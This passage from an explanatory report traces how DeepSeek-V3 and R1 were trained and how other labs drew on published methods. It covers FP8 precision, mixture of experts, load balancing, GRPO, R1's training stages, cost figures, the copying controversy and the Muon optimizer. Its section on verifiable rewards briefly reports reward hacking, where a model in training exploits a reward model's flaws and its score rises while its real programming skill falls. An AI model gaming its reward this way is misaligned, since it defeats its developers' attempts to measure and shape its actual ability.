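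Some parts of the model stayed in 16 or 32 bits because they are sensitive to rounding or take little computation. These include the embedding module (which turns tokens into vectors), the output layer, the normalization steps, attention, and the modules that choose experts. DeepSeek kept the master parameters and accumulated gradients in 32 bits and the optimizer's running averages in BF16.

To measure the damage from rounding, DeepSeek trained two mixture-of-experts models in both FP8 and BF16, one with about 16 billion parameters on 1.33 trillion tokens and the other with about 230 billion on about 0.9 trillion. The FP8 versions' loss stayed within 0.25% of the BF16 versions', which DeepSeek considers within the normal randomness of training. It didn't repeat the comparison on V3. Zhao and colleagues explain that a complete set of full-size tests would cost too much, so DeepSeek tests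 each method on small models, tunes it briefly at larger scale and then combines all the methods in one full run. V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as either test model, so the 0.25% figure doesn't rule out a larger gap late in training. The evidence from V3 is weaker but encouraging, since DeepSeek reports that it never had to go back to an earlier save of the model, and V3 turned out well.

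### Who had trained in FP8 before

FP8 training predates 2024. *Efficient Post-training Quantization with FP8 Formats* (2023) traces the research back to 2018, when Wang and colleagues proposed E5M2 for training. Sun and colleagues suggested combining it with E4M3 a year later. *Training and inference of large language models using 8-bit floating point* (2023) notes that two groups independently recommended a pair of formats in 2022. One of them, Micikevicius and colleagues, trained GPT-style models with up to 175 billion parameters and got almost the same results as in 16 bits. The largest model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 6.68 in 8 bits and 6.65 in 16 bits, although the 16-bit run was only three-quarters finished. By October 2023, *FP8-LM* (2023) described the industry as having moved from 32 bits to 16 "and now even 8-bit precision for AI model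 training".

Most of the experiments by Micikevicius and colleagues, including the largest, simulated FP8 by rounding numbers to FP8 values but doing the arithmetic in 16 bits. Emulating FP8 arithmetic exactly would have been too slow for large models. This kind of simulation can't reveal that a chip adds up products inaccurately, a fault DeepSeek found in the H800 and worked around.

The leaders may well have solved the same problems privately. In January 2025 SemiAnalysis, a firm that researches the chip industry, published *DeepSeek Debates*, in which Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) wrote that leading US labs had been training in FP8 "for some time". They gave no evidence, and the leaders publish too little for anyone to check. The claim is plausible, though, because Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that Nvidia's software had supported FP8 training for some time before V3. Zhao and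 colleagues claim only that V3 was the first large open model to use FP8 in training.

If Patel and colleagues are right, the leaders gained little or nothing from the general idea. They could still compare details with their own recipes, such as the size of the tiles or the use of E4M3 for gradients. Labs that had never trained this way gained much more, because DeepSeek had published working settings and at least one that failed. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) calls FP8 training "widely adopted", and its FP8 baseline used the same 1×128 tiles and 128×128 blocks as V3. Meta's Llama 4 also combined FP8 with a mixture of experts.

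### From eight bits to four

Nvidia wrote that paper to show that training can work in 4 bits. Its Blackwell chips multiply 4-bit numbers two to three times as fast as FP8 ones, but a 4-bit number can only be 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Training in 4 bits therefore depends much more on scaling. In Nvidia's format, NVFP4, every 16 numbers share a scale, which is itself an FP8 number. This is the same principle as DeepSeek's tiles. An industry group had standardised formats of this kind, called microscaling, in 2023, and DeepSeek noted in its V3 report that its method resembled them.

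Nvidia trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4 and again in FP8. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1% worse for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5% worse at the end. It scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, compared with 62.62% for the FP8 model. On code it averaged 56.7%, compared with 59.5%, a gap that Nvidia suspected was partly noise. Training in NVFP4 required randomised rounding for gradients, so that errors wouldn't lean in one direction, and spreading each outlier's size across its neighbours before rounding. It also required square blocks of 16×16 for the parameters, similar to DeepSeek's. Nvidia kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16 because training diverged when every layer used 4 bits.

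A year later, 4-bit training still lost some accuracy. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several recipes published by Nvidia and others, and tested the result on two models over a trillion tokens. The final loss was just under 1.2% higher than with BF16 for an 8-billion-parameter model and about 0.8% higher for a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts. These gaps were 0.24 and 0.36 percentage points smaller than with Nvidia's 2025 recipe. With every layer in 4 bits, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after more than 300 billion tokens.

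Agrusa and colleagues also found that weaker recipes often looked better at first, and that the ranking didn't settle until well past 150 billion tokens. A lab can't judge such a recipe from a short experiment, so a published long run is very useful to other labs. Nvidia publishes these results partly because it sells the chips that run NVFP4, a motive the leading labs don't have.

### A mixture of experts

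In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token passes through the same large feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The model can then have many parameters without using all of them on every token.

V3 uses experts in all but its first three layers. Each of these layers has one shared expert, which processes every token, and 256 routed experts, of which each token uses eight. The model stores a trained vector **e**<sub>*i*</sub> for each routed expert and compares it with the token's vector **u** to get a score between 0 and 1:

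$$s_i = \text{Sigmoid}\left(\mathbf{u}^{T}\mathbf{e}_i\right)$$

The router selects the eight experts with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs and that of the shared expert:

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{u} + \text{Shared}(\mathbf{u}) + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top 8}} g_i\,\text{Expert}_i(\mathbf{u})$$

The weight *g<sub>i</sub>* is the expert's score divided by the total score of the eight.

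V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training it took 250 billion operations per token, compared with 394 billion for Alibaba's dense Qwen model with 72 billion parameters and 2,448 billion for Meta's dense Llama model with 405 billion. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base model beat the 405-billion-parameter Llama on most benchmarks, with about a tenth of the training computation per token. The models also differ in their data and in many other ways, so the result isn't due to experts alone.

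Google researchers published a large mixture of experts in 2017 and later a system called GShard that used the same idea. In *DeepSeekMoE* (January 2024), DeepSeek split the experts into many small ones and set some aside as shared experts. The router can combine small experts in more ways. V3 uses eight of its 256 routed experts for each token, which allows about 400 trillion combinations. If it had 32 routed experts, each eight times as large, and used one per token, it would have as many parameters and do as much arithmetic per token, but it could treat a token in only 32 ways. A shared expert can learn what nearly all tokens need, such as common grammar, which leaves the others free to specialise.

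DeepSeek tested the design on a 16-billion-parameter model, which performed about as well as Meta's dense LLaMA 2 7B and DeepSeek's own dense 7-billion-parameter model with about 40% of the computation. The comparison with DeepSeek's own model is probably fairer, since models from the same lab are more likely to share data and training methods.

### Balancing the experts

Without load balancing, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. According to *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026), the other experts then get too little training to become useful, and the overused ones become bottlenecks. In a large training run, different chips hold different experts, so most chips would have to wait for the busiest one.

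The standard remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty that the developer adds to the ordinary prediction error during training:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, n \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i P_i$$

Here *n* is the number of experts, *f<sub>i</sub>* is the share of tokens that went to expert *i*, *P<sub>i</sub>* is the average probability the router gave that expert, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Uneven loads raise the penalty. But training now has two aims, so the penalty can push a token away from the expert that would handle it best.

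DeepSeek's alternative, from *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), gives each expert a bias, a small number that the router adds to its score when choosing the top eight. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of every overloaded expert and raises that of every underloaded one by a fixed amount, 0.001 in V3. Suppose an overloaded expert and an underloaded one are competing for the last place for a token, with scores of 0.62 and 0.60. After eleven steps, their adjusted scores are 0.609 and 0.611, and the token goes to the underloaded expert. The bias affects only which experts are chosen. The weight *g<sub>i</sub>* still depends on the original score, so the balancing adds nothing to the loss.

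The original paper tested the method on models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. For V3, DeepSeek repeated the test on models with 16 and 229 billion. The larger one did better on most benchmarks without the auxiliary loss. Its score rose from 70.7% to 74.5% on school maths problems and from 40.2% to 46.3% on HumanEval, a coding test, but fell from 68.3% to 67.2% on the exam questions in MMLU. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain there is about ten problems.

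A further experiment in the V3 report shows where the gain came from. DeepSeek's usual auxiliary loss balanced the experts within each sequence, a single stretch of text. The bias method balances them across a whole batch, the thousands of sequences in one training step. This is less strict, because an expert on code can be idle during a novel if it gets enough code elsewhere in the batch. DeepSeek also tried an auxiliary loss that worked across the batch. The table gives the prediction error for each method (lower is better).

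| Balancing method | 1B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary loss within each sequence | 2.258 | 2.085 |
| Bias, across the batch | 2.253 | 2.080 |
| Auxiliary loss across the batch | 2.253 | 2.080 |

The two batch-wide methods tied on both models, so the benefit came from balancing across the batch, not from removing the auxiliary loss. A leader that already balanced its experts this way would probably gain no quality from DeepSeek's method. The name "auxiliary-loss-free" is slightly misleading, because V3 kept a very weak auxiliary loss, with a strength of 0.0001, to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence.

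### Fitting the model to the chips

Using many experts reduces arithmetic but adds communication, because each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back. DeepSeek found that, without countermeasures, V3 would have spent about as much time communicating as computing. The H800 chips used for training made this worse, because their direct links to other chips in the same machine ran at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 900 on the H100. Nvidia had slowed the links to meet the US export rules of the time.

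DeepSeek limited the router to sending each token to experts in at most four machines, which reduced traffic on the slow connections between machines. A scheduling method called DualPipe let chips compute on one group of tokens while they sent or received data for another. Activations in FP8 also took half as long to send as in BF16. DeepSeek reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for handling communication.

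Some of these techniques are of limited use to a lab with faster links, which has less reason to restrict where tokens go or to give up 15% of a chip's processing units. The tile sizes and the balancing method don't depend on slow links, so they are easier for such a lab to adopt.

DeepSeek also trained V3 with multi-token prediction, in which an extra layer predicts the token after next, so each position in the text provides more training. DeepSeek credits the idea to a 2024 paper by Gloeckle and colleagues but adapted it. In a test on the 229-billion-parameter model, the method raised the HumanEval score from 44.5% to 53.7% and lowered the MMLU score from 67.5% to 66.6%. Developers can discard the extra layer after training or use it to draft tokens in advance, which Zhao and colleagues say makes generation 1.8 times as fast.

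### What $5.576 million paid for

DeepSeek reported the chip-hours used to train V3 and converted them to dollars by assuming an H800 rents for $2 per hour.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training took less than two months on 2,048 chips. At 250 billion operations per token, 14.8 trillion tokens need about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, or roughly 390 trillion per second for each chip. Zhao and colleagues say modern chips can do hundreds of trillions of operations per second, so the reported training time is believable, although outsiders can't confirm the number of tokens.

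Many news stories treated the $5.576 million as the cost of building V3. DeepSeek had written that the sum covers only the official training run and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". The sum also excludes salaries and the cost of collecting data. DeepSeek owns most of its chips and used a rental price only to express the run in dollars, so the figure is not what the company spent.

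To fill in the missing part, Patel and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion and that running them costs another $944 million. They also wrote that multi-head latent attention alone took a team several months to develop. These are an outside firm's estimates, and DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it. Patel and colleagues think the two companies have about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, plus other chips. If so, V3's official run used less than 2% of the hours that those 20,000 chips provide in a year.

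A fair comparison with a leading lab is between the costs of final training runs. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released about six months before V3, cost tens of millions of dollars to train. On that basis, V3 was several times cheaper, but this gap is much smaller than the one between V3's $5.576 million and the billions that leading labs raise from investors.

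## DeepSeek-R1: publishing a method that a leader had kept private

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. It did far better than earlier models on hard maths, coding and science questions. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that announced o1, credits a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" but doesn't explain how the algorithm works. OpenAI also hid most of the reasoning from users, as the software developer Simon Willison described at the time in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

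In January 2025, a little over four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on many of the same tests. Anyone could download the weights, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) described how the company had trained the model. DeepSeek later expanded the paper for peer review.

### Rewarding answers that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a question, receives a score (the reward), and has its parameters adjusted to make high-scoring answers more likely. For a chatbot, the score usually comes from a reward model, a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer. DeepSeek instead used simple rules for maths, code and logic. On a maths problem, the model had to put its final answer in a box, and a program gave 1 if it matched the known answer and 0 otherwise. For code, the program ran the model's solution against tests. A minor rule rewarded the model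 for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer. The reward did not depend on the quality of the reasoning, so DeepSeek needed questions with known answers but not human-written worked solutions.

The method only suits tasks whose answers can be checked reliably. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because it couldn't easily tell whether a proof was correct. It also avoided reward models for reasoning tasks, because a model in training tends to find and exploit their flaws, a problem called reward hacking. In one of DeepSeek's runs with a reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model being trained got worse at competitive programming.

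### How GRPO works

The algorithm behind R1 is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek had published it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that February, seven months before o1 came out. ("Policy" is the term in reinforcement learning for the model being trained.)

A correct answer means less when the question is easy, so the training algorithm has to compare each reward with the expected reward. The standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, called the value model, to predict the reward from a partial answer. The value model is usually about as large as the main model, so it takes a lot of memory and computation. The reward is also hard to predict when the main model reasons at length, because it may reverse a conclusion halfway through.

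GRPO doesn't need a value model. The model writes a group of *G* answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward *r<sub>i</sub>* with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

The result, *A<sub>i</sub>*, is the answer's advantage, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. Training then adjusts the parameters to raise this quantity, averaged over many questions:

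$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big]$$

*ρ<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of answer *i* under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip function keeps this ratio between 1 − *ε* and 1 + *ε*, so that a few lucky answers can't change the model too much in one step. *D<sub>i</sub>* measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy of itself, and *β* sets how heavily that drift is penalized.

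Suppose a model writes four answers and gets two right. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the right answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The table, which leaves out the drift penalty, shows what happens when an adjustment makes each right answer 10% more likely and each wrong one 10% less likely.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Ratio after the adjustment | Ratio × advantage |
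|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (right) | 1 | +1 | 1.1 | +1.1 |
| Second (right) | 1 | +1 | 1.1 | +1.1 |
| Third (wrong) | 0 | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Fourth (wrong) | 0 | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |

The last column averages 0.1. It averaged 0 before the adjustment, when every ratio was 1, so the adjustment was an improvement. If *ε* is 0.2, the average can't rise above 0.2, and the model gains nothing by changing the probabilities by more than 20% in this step. If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would have equaled the average reward and the model would have learned nothing from the question. So the training questions have to be hard enough that the model sometimes fails, but not so hard that it always does.

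The algorithm applies the ratio to each token of an answer. For the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set *ε* to 10, so a token's probability could rise elevenfold before the limit took effect. DeepSeek had found that tighter limits cut off the learning signal from many tokens and that looser ones could make training unstable.

GRPO's main benefit is that it uses fewer computing resources than PPO. DeepSeek compared the two on a 16-billion-parameter model, and PPO did considerably worse with the setting that most public software uses. After careful tuning, PPO nearly matched GRPO.

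### R1-Zero

DeepSeek first created R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to V3's base model, without showing it any examples of how to reason. Training ran for 10,400 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers in all. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the model answered each question many times and DeepSeek took the most common answer, the score was 86.7%.

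The model's answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek describes this as the model discovering for itself how to reflect on its work. However, DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length to about 65,000 tokens at step 8,200, and says that both scores and lengths jumped as a result. It also acknowledges that V3's base model had already read a lot of step-by-step reasoning on the web. Reinforcement learning seems to have picked out and strengthened habits that the base model could already imitate.

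The base model mattered a lot. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no real gains on AIME, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters did improve. A lab that tried the method only on a small model could easily have given up on it.

### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read, sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer, and followed instructions poorly. DeepSeek fixed these problems in four stages:

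1. It collected a few thousand correct, readable solutions from R1-Zero. People and another model rewrote them in a more natural style, and DeepSeek trained V3's base model to imitate them. This produced a model called Dev1.
2. It ran GRPO on Dev1, with an extra reward for staying in one language, to get Dev2.
3. It had Dev2 answer many more questions and kept about 600,000 good examples. It added about 200,000 on writing, translation and other general tasks, and trained the base model on the whole set to get Dev3.
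4. It ran GRPO again, adding reward models for helpfulness and safety only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, to limit reward hacking. The result was R1.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
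| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |

Training Dev1 to imitate rewritten solutions lowered its AIME score by almost 19 points, most of which the next stage recovered. R1-Zero still beat the finished R1 on GPQA and on a Chinese maths olympiad, where it scored 88.1% to R1's 78.8%. Making the model pleasant to use apparently weakened its reasoning on some tests.

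DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to train six smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. A distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. A model of the same size scored 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps. For labs with few chips, R1's outputs were therefore more useful than its algorithm.

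### What the peer-reviewed version reports

*Nature* published the study in September 2025 as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The main text gives the same AIME scores for R1-Zero, 15.6% at the start of training and 77.9% at the end, and 79.8% for R1. OpenAI had reported 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. AIME 2025 is a better test because it took place after DeepSeek had trained R1, so no discussion of its questions could have been in the training data. R1 scored 75% on it and o1 scored 80%. R1 also came close to o1 in programming contests but was well behind on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, scoring 30.1% to o1's 47.0%.

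The expanded paper estimates that training R1 cost $294,000, assuming the same rental price as for V3. This consists of $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for generating training examples, and $82,000 for R1 itself. The total is about 5% of the figure for V3. It excludes the cost of V3, on which R1 depends, and DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model.

The figure supports Amodei's guess in January 2025 that producing R1 from V3 "was probably very cheap". He considered V3 the real innovation and R1 much less interesting because it essentially replicated o1. He thought several companies could make good reasoning models at that point because everyone was spending so little on the reinforcement-learning stage. He expected this to end quickly as companies raised that spending to hundreds of millions of dollars or more. The four months between o1 and R1 may therefore reflect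 how cheap the first version of the method was more than how long a leader can usually keep a method to itself.

### Independent discovery or copying?

Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, congratulated DeepSeek on X in late January 2025 and wrote that its paper showed it had independently found some of the core ideas that OpenAI had found on its way to o1. A competitor has little reason to concede this, so the statement is strong evidence of independent discovery. But Chen didn't say which ideas he meant, and OpenAI had already announced that large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought worked, so other labs knew this before committing months to the approach.

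That same week, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had proof that DeepSeek had distilled its models, according to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, cited "substantial evidence" on television but, according to Fortune (2025), gave no details. AP News' *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (2025) reported that neither Sacks nor OpenAI had disclosed specific evidence. Amodei took no position on the reports.

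DeepSeek denies deliberate copying but concedes that some of OpenAI's output reached its models. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of these contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly. To test whether the reasoning method needed such answers, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, a maths model that Alibaba released in August 2024, before OpenAI released o1. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version and 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

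This experiment shows that the method can teach a model to reason better without any text from o1. It can't show what went into R1, and the model's score of 22.3% is far below R1's 79.8%. Outside researchers still found the rebuttal fairly persuasive. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Huan Sun of Ohio State University called it as convincing as any publication could be. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, said he couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's examples, but other labs' attempts to replicate R1 suggested to him that the method didn't need them.

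Chen's statement and OpenAI's accusation could both be true, because DeepSeek could have worked out the training method itself and still trained on some of OpenAI's text. GRPO came out before o1, so DeepSeek can't have taken it from there, and it would have struggled to copy o1's reasoning because OpenAI hid most of it. If DeepSeek did use OpenAI's outputs, it more likely used ordinary answers, which might have improved V3 but wouldn't have taught it to reason at length.

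### Who gained from the publication

Multi-head latent attention had not been published before DeepSeek described it, so any leader could have found it worth testing. When R1 was published, at least one leader already had the central idea and a finished product. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had also found that reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on maths and coding. These companies mainly learned from the paper that a rival had caught up.

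Other followers gained far more, including working settings, a list of failures and a reason to believe that the method would work for them. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes SWE-RL, a project that applied GRPO to software repair by rewarding a model for code changes similar to the ones human programmers had made. The model solved 41% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, which was the best result for a medium-sized model at the time.

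### What leaders could still learn

The failures DeepSeek reported may have been useful even to OpenAI. DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score each step of the reasoning, but couldn't define or judge the steps reliably. It also tried Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible moves and which Google DeepMind had used for the board game Go. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek couldn't train a model to judge them well enough. Plain rewards for correct final answers worked better than either method. OpenAI's researchers had published work on process reward models, so if OpenAI was still using them, the paper gave it a reason to try something simpler. No one outside the company knows whether it was, and DeepSeek warned that its failures didn't prove the methods unworkable.

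Leaders can also draw on other researchers' later work on GRPO. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to use tools on maths problems, follows a variant called DAPO in dropping the drift penalty and letting the probabilities of unlikely tokens rise further in each step. Another variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division by the standard deviation. If one answer in 16 is right, the division raises that answer's advantage from 0.94 to 3.87, so questions that the model nearly always gets wrong have a large influence on training. By July 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) had set out how the three methods are related. Each variant makes a small change to a formula, which a leader could easily test against its own method. Outsiders can't tell whether any leader has done so.

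R1 may also have pressured leaders to show users more of a model's reasoning. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, compared R1 and o1 on the same question and found that o1 took about as long but displayed nothing while it worked. Amodei suspected that R1 drew so much attention partly because it was the first model to show its chain of thought, and he credited DeepSeek with showing that users find this interesting. A leader could copy this feature without reading the paper. But rivals can train their own models on the reasoning that a leader displays, and DeepSeek had just shown with its distilled models how well that works.

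## Published scale tests: what followers' experiments save others

DeepSeek's list of failed approaches in the R1 paper gave other labs a reason to skip some experiments. Reports of methods that worked can save even more. Labs have more ideas for better attention or optimizers than they can try, because such an idea takes only a few equations to write down. Finding out whether it still works in a large training run requires an experiment called a scale test.

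Suppose a lab has ten candidate methods, of which one works, and tests them in random order. It will need between five and six tests on average to find the one that works. If a rival has already published which one it is, the lab needs only one test, to check that the method also works with its own recipe.

### How much computation new methods take

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated how much computation researchers use to develop new methods. He catalogued 36 pre-training methods used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each method, he went back to the paper that introduced it, estimated the operations needed to train every model in its experiments, and added them up.

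| Method | Developer | Year | Operations in the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Google | 2017 | 4.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Grouped-query attention | Google | 2023 | 1.9 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| Load balancing without an auxiliary loss | DeepSeek | 2024 | 2.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
| DeepSeekMoE | DeepSeek | 2024 | 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Multi-head latent attention | DeepSeek | 2024 | 1.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
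| Multi-token prediction (original) | Meta | 2024 | 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> |

DeepSeek's experiments on multi-head latent attention took about 4,000 times as much computation as Google's on the Transformer. Barnett found that the typical computation used in such experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computation per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so developers were spending more on their experiments. Nine of the 36 methods needed almost no training because they do the same calculation faster, and a developer only has to check that the results match.

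DeepSeek ran the experiments for five of the 17 methods on Barnett's list for V3. He mentions this as a sign of bias in his data, since companies tend to cite their own work. Three of the five are the DeepSeek methods in the table. The other two are ideas that other labs had published and DeepSeek tested itself: multi-token prediction and fill-in-the-middle training, in which a model learns to complete a gap in a piece of code. He estimates that the experiments on these five methods took 5.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, about 15% of V3's final training run, and that the experiments on the other twelve took 5.7 × 10<sup>23</sup>. By this measure, DeepSeek got about as much experimental evidence from other people's papers as it produced itself.

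These sums are small for a leading lab. At the chip prices and speeds that DeepSeek reported for V3, the experiments on its five methods would have cost less than $1 million. Barnett also found that researchers could have developed about half of the 36 methods with no more computation than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. But his figures cover only published experiments and leave out failed attempts. He also notes that confirming a method at full scale often takes much more computation than inventing it. Staff time is another cost. A leader probably saves little by skipping the original small experiments, and more by learning which ideas held up and how they behaved in a large run.

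Developers of open models already use published results this way. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of open models, takes the number of layers, their width and the attention-head settings for three of its models from Alibaba's Qwen3. Its two largest models follow DeepSeekMoE, and like DeepSeek-V3 they use ordinary dense networks in the first three layers. The developers treated these settings as established and could focus their own experiments on three new components.

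### Muon, a new optimizer

AdamW, the usual optimizer, sets the size of each parameter's change separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024 after using it to set speed records for training small models, treats each matrix of parameters as a whole. Mathematically, any matrix of proposed changes is a combination of separate directions, each with its own strength:

$$M = U\Sigma V^{T} \quad\longrightarrow\quad UV^{T}$$

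*U* and *V* hold the directions, and Σ holds the strengths, called singular values. A few strong directions usually dominate. Muon sets every strength to about one, so the model also learns in the weak directions.

Calculating *U* and *V* exactly is slow on AI chips, so Muon gets close to *UV<sup>T</sup>* by repeated multiplication:

$$M_k = aM_{k-1} + b\left(M_{k-1}M_{k-1}^{T}\right)M_{k-1} + c\left(M_{k-1}M_{k-1}^{T}\right)^2M_{k-1}$$

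Each round turns a singular value *s* into *as* + *bs*³ + *cs*⁵. *DeepSeek-V4* reports using coefficients of 3.4445, −4.7750 and 2.0315 for the first eight rounds, which raise a singular value of 0.1 to 0.34 after one round and 0.99 after two. With these coefficients, the value keeps moving between about 0.7 and 1.2, so DeepSeek finishes with two rounds that use 2, −1.5 and 0.5. These take a value of 0.7 to 0.97 and then to 1.00.

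In early 2025 Moonshot tested whether Muon worked beyond small models by training Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight is a mixture of experts that uses 3 billion of its 16 billion parameters for each token. *MuonAll* (2025) describes two changes to Muon. Moonshot added weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, and adjusted the size of each matrix's update. Muon evens out the strengths of an update's directions, which leaves a typical entry in the update to an *n* by *m* matrix with a size of 1/√max(*n*, *m*), so larger matrices would change more slowly. Moonshot corrected this by multiplying the update by √max(*n*, *m*), which is 64 for a 4,096 by 1,024 matrix. It reported that Muon needed about half as much computation as AdamW to reach the same result, a compute multiplier of about 2x.

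That result came from a model far smaller than those the leaders train. *Dion* (April 2025) estimated that in a run the size of Meta's Llama 3 405B, which took about a million steps, Muon would in theory add only 0.5% to the computation. The real figure would be higher because existing software made chips repeat one another's work.

Moonshot tested the Muon optimizer at scale with Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters released in July 2025. According to *Kimi K2* (2025), pre-training covered 15.5 trillion tokens "without a single loss spike". Under Muon, attention scores can keep growing until training becomes unstable, so Moonshot used a variant called MuonClip, which shrinks the query and key matrices when the scores pass a limit. DeepSeek then adopted Muon for V4 and credited both Jordan's work and Moonshot's. It left out the clipping because V4 already controls the size of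 queries and keys before comparing them.

The table estimates the size of these runs with the rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter and token.

| Model trained with Muon | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight | 3 billion | 5.7 trillion | 1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

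In little more than a year, followers showed that Muon works in runs up to about 100 times the size of Moonlight's. K2 and V4 don't show how much it saves at that scale, since neither company would train such a model again with AdamW just to compare. Smaller comparisons support Moonshot's claim that Muon is better. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested both optimizers on two models of Nvidia's Nemotron type, using up to about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the normal batch size and, unlike AdamW, kept improving as the batches grew. Larger batches let a developer spread each training step over more chips, so this finding should interest the labs with the most chips.

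The same experiments showed that Muon works best when used on only some parts of a model. Training went better when one type of small filter stayed on AdamW. DeepSeek likewise kept AdamW for V4's embedding module and output layer, among other parts. Jordan has since joined OpenAI, so OpenAI doesn't need the followers' papers to learn how Muon works, but it could still learn from them how Muon behaves in other companies' large runs. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI uses Muon for its main models.

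### Gated attention

In standard attention, the softmax function makes each head's weights sum to one, so a head still has to put its weight somewhere when nothing in the text is relevant. Models usually learn to put it on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.

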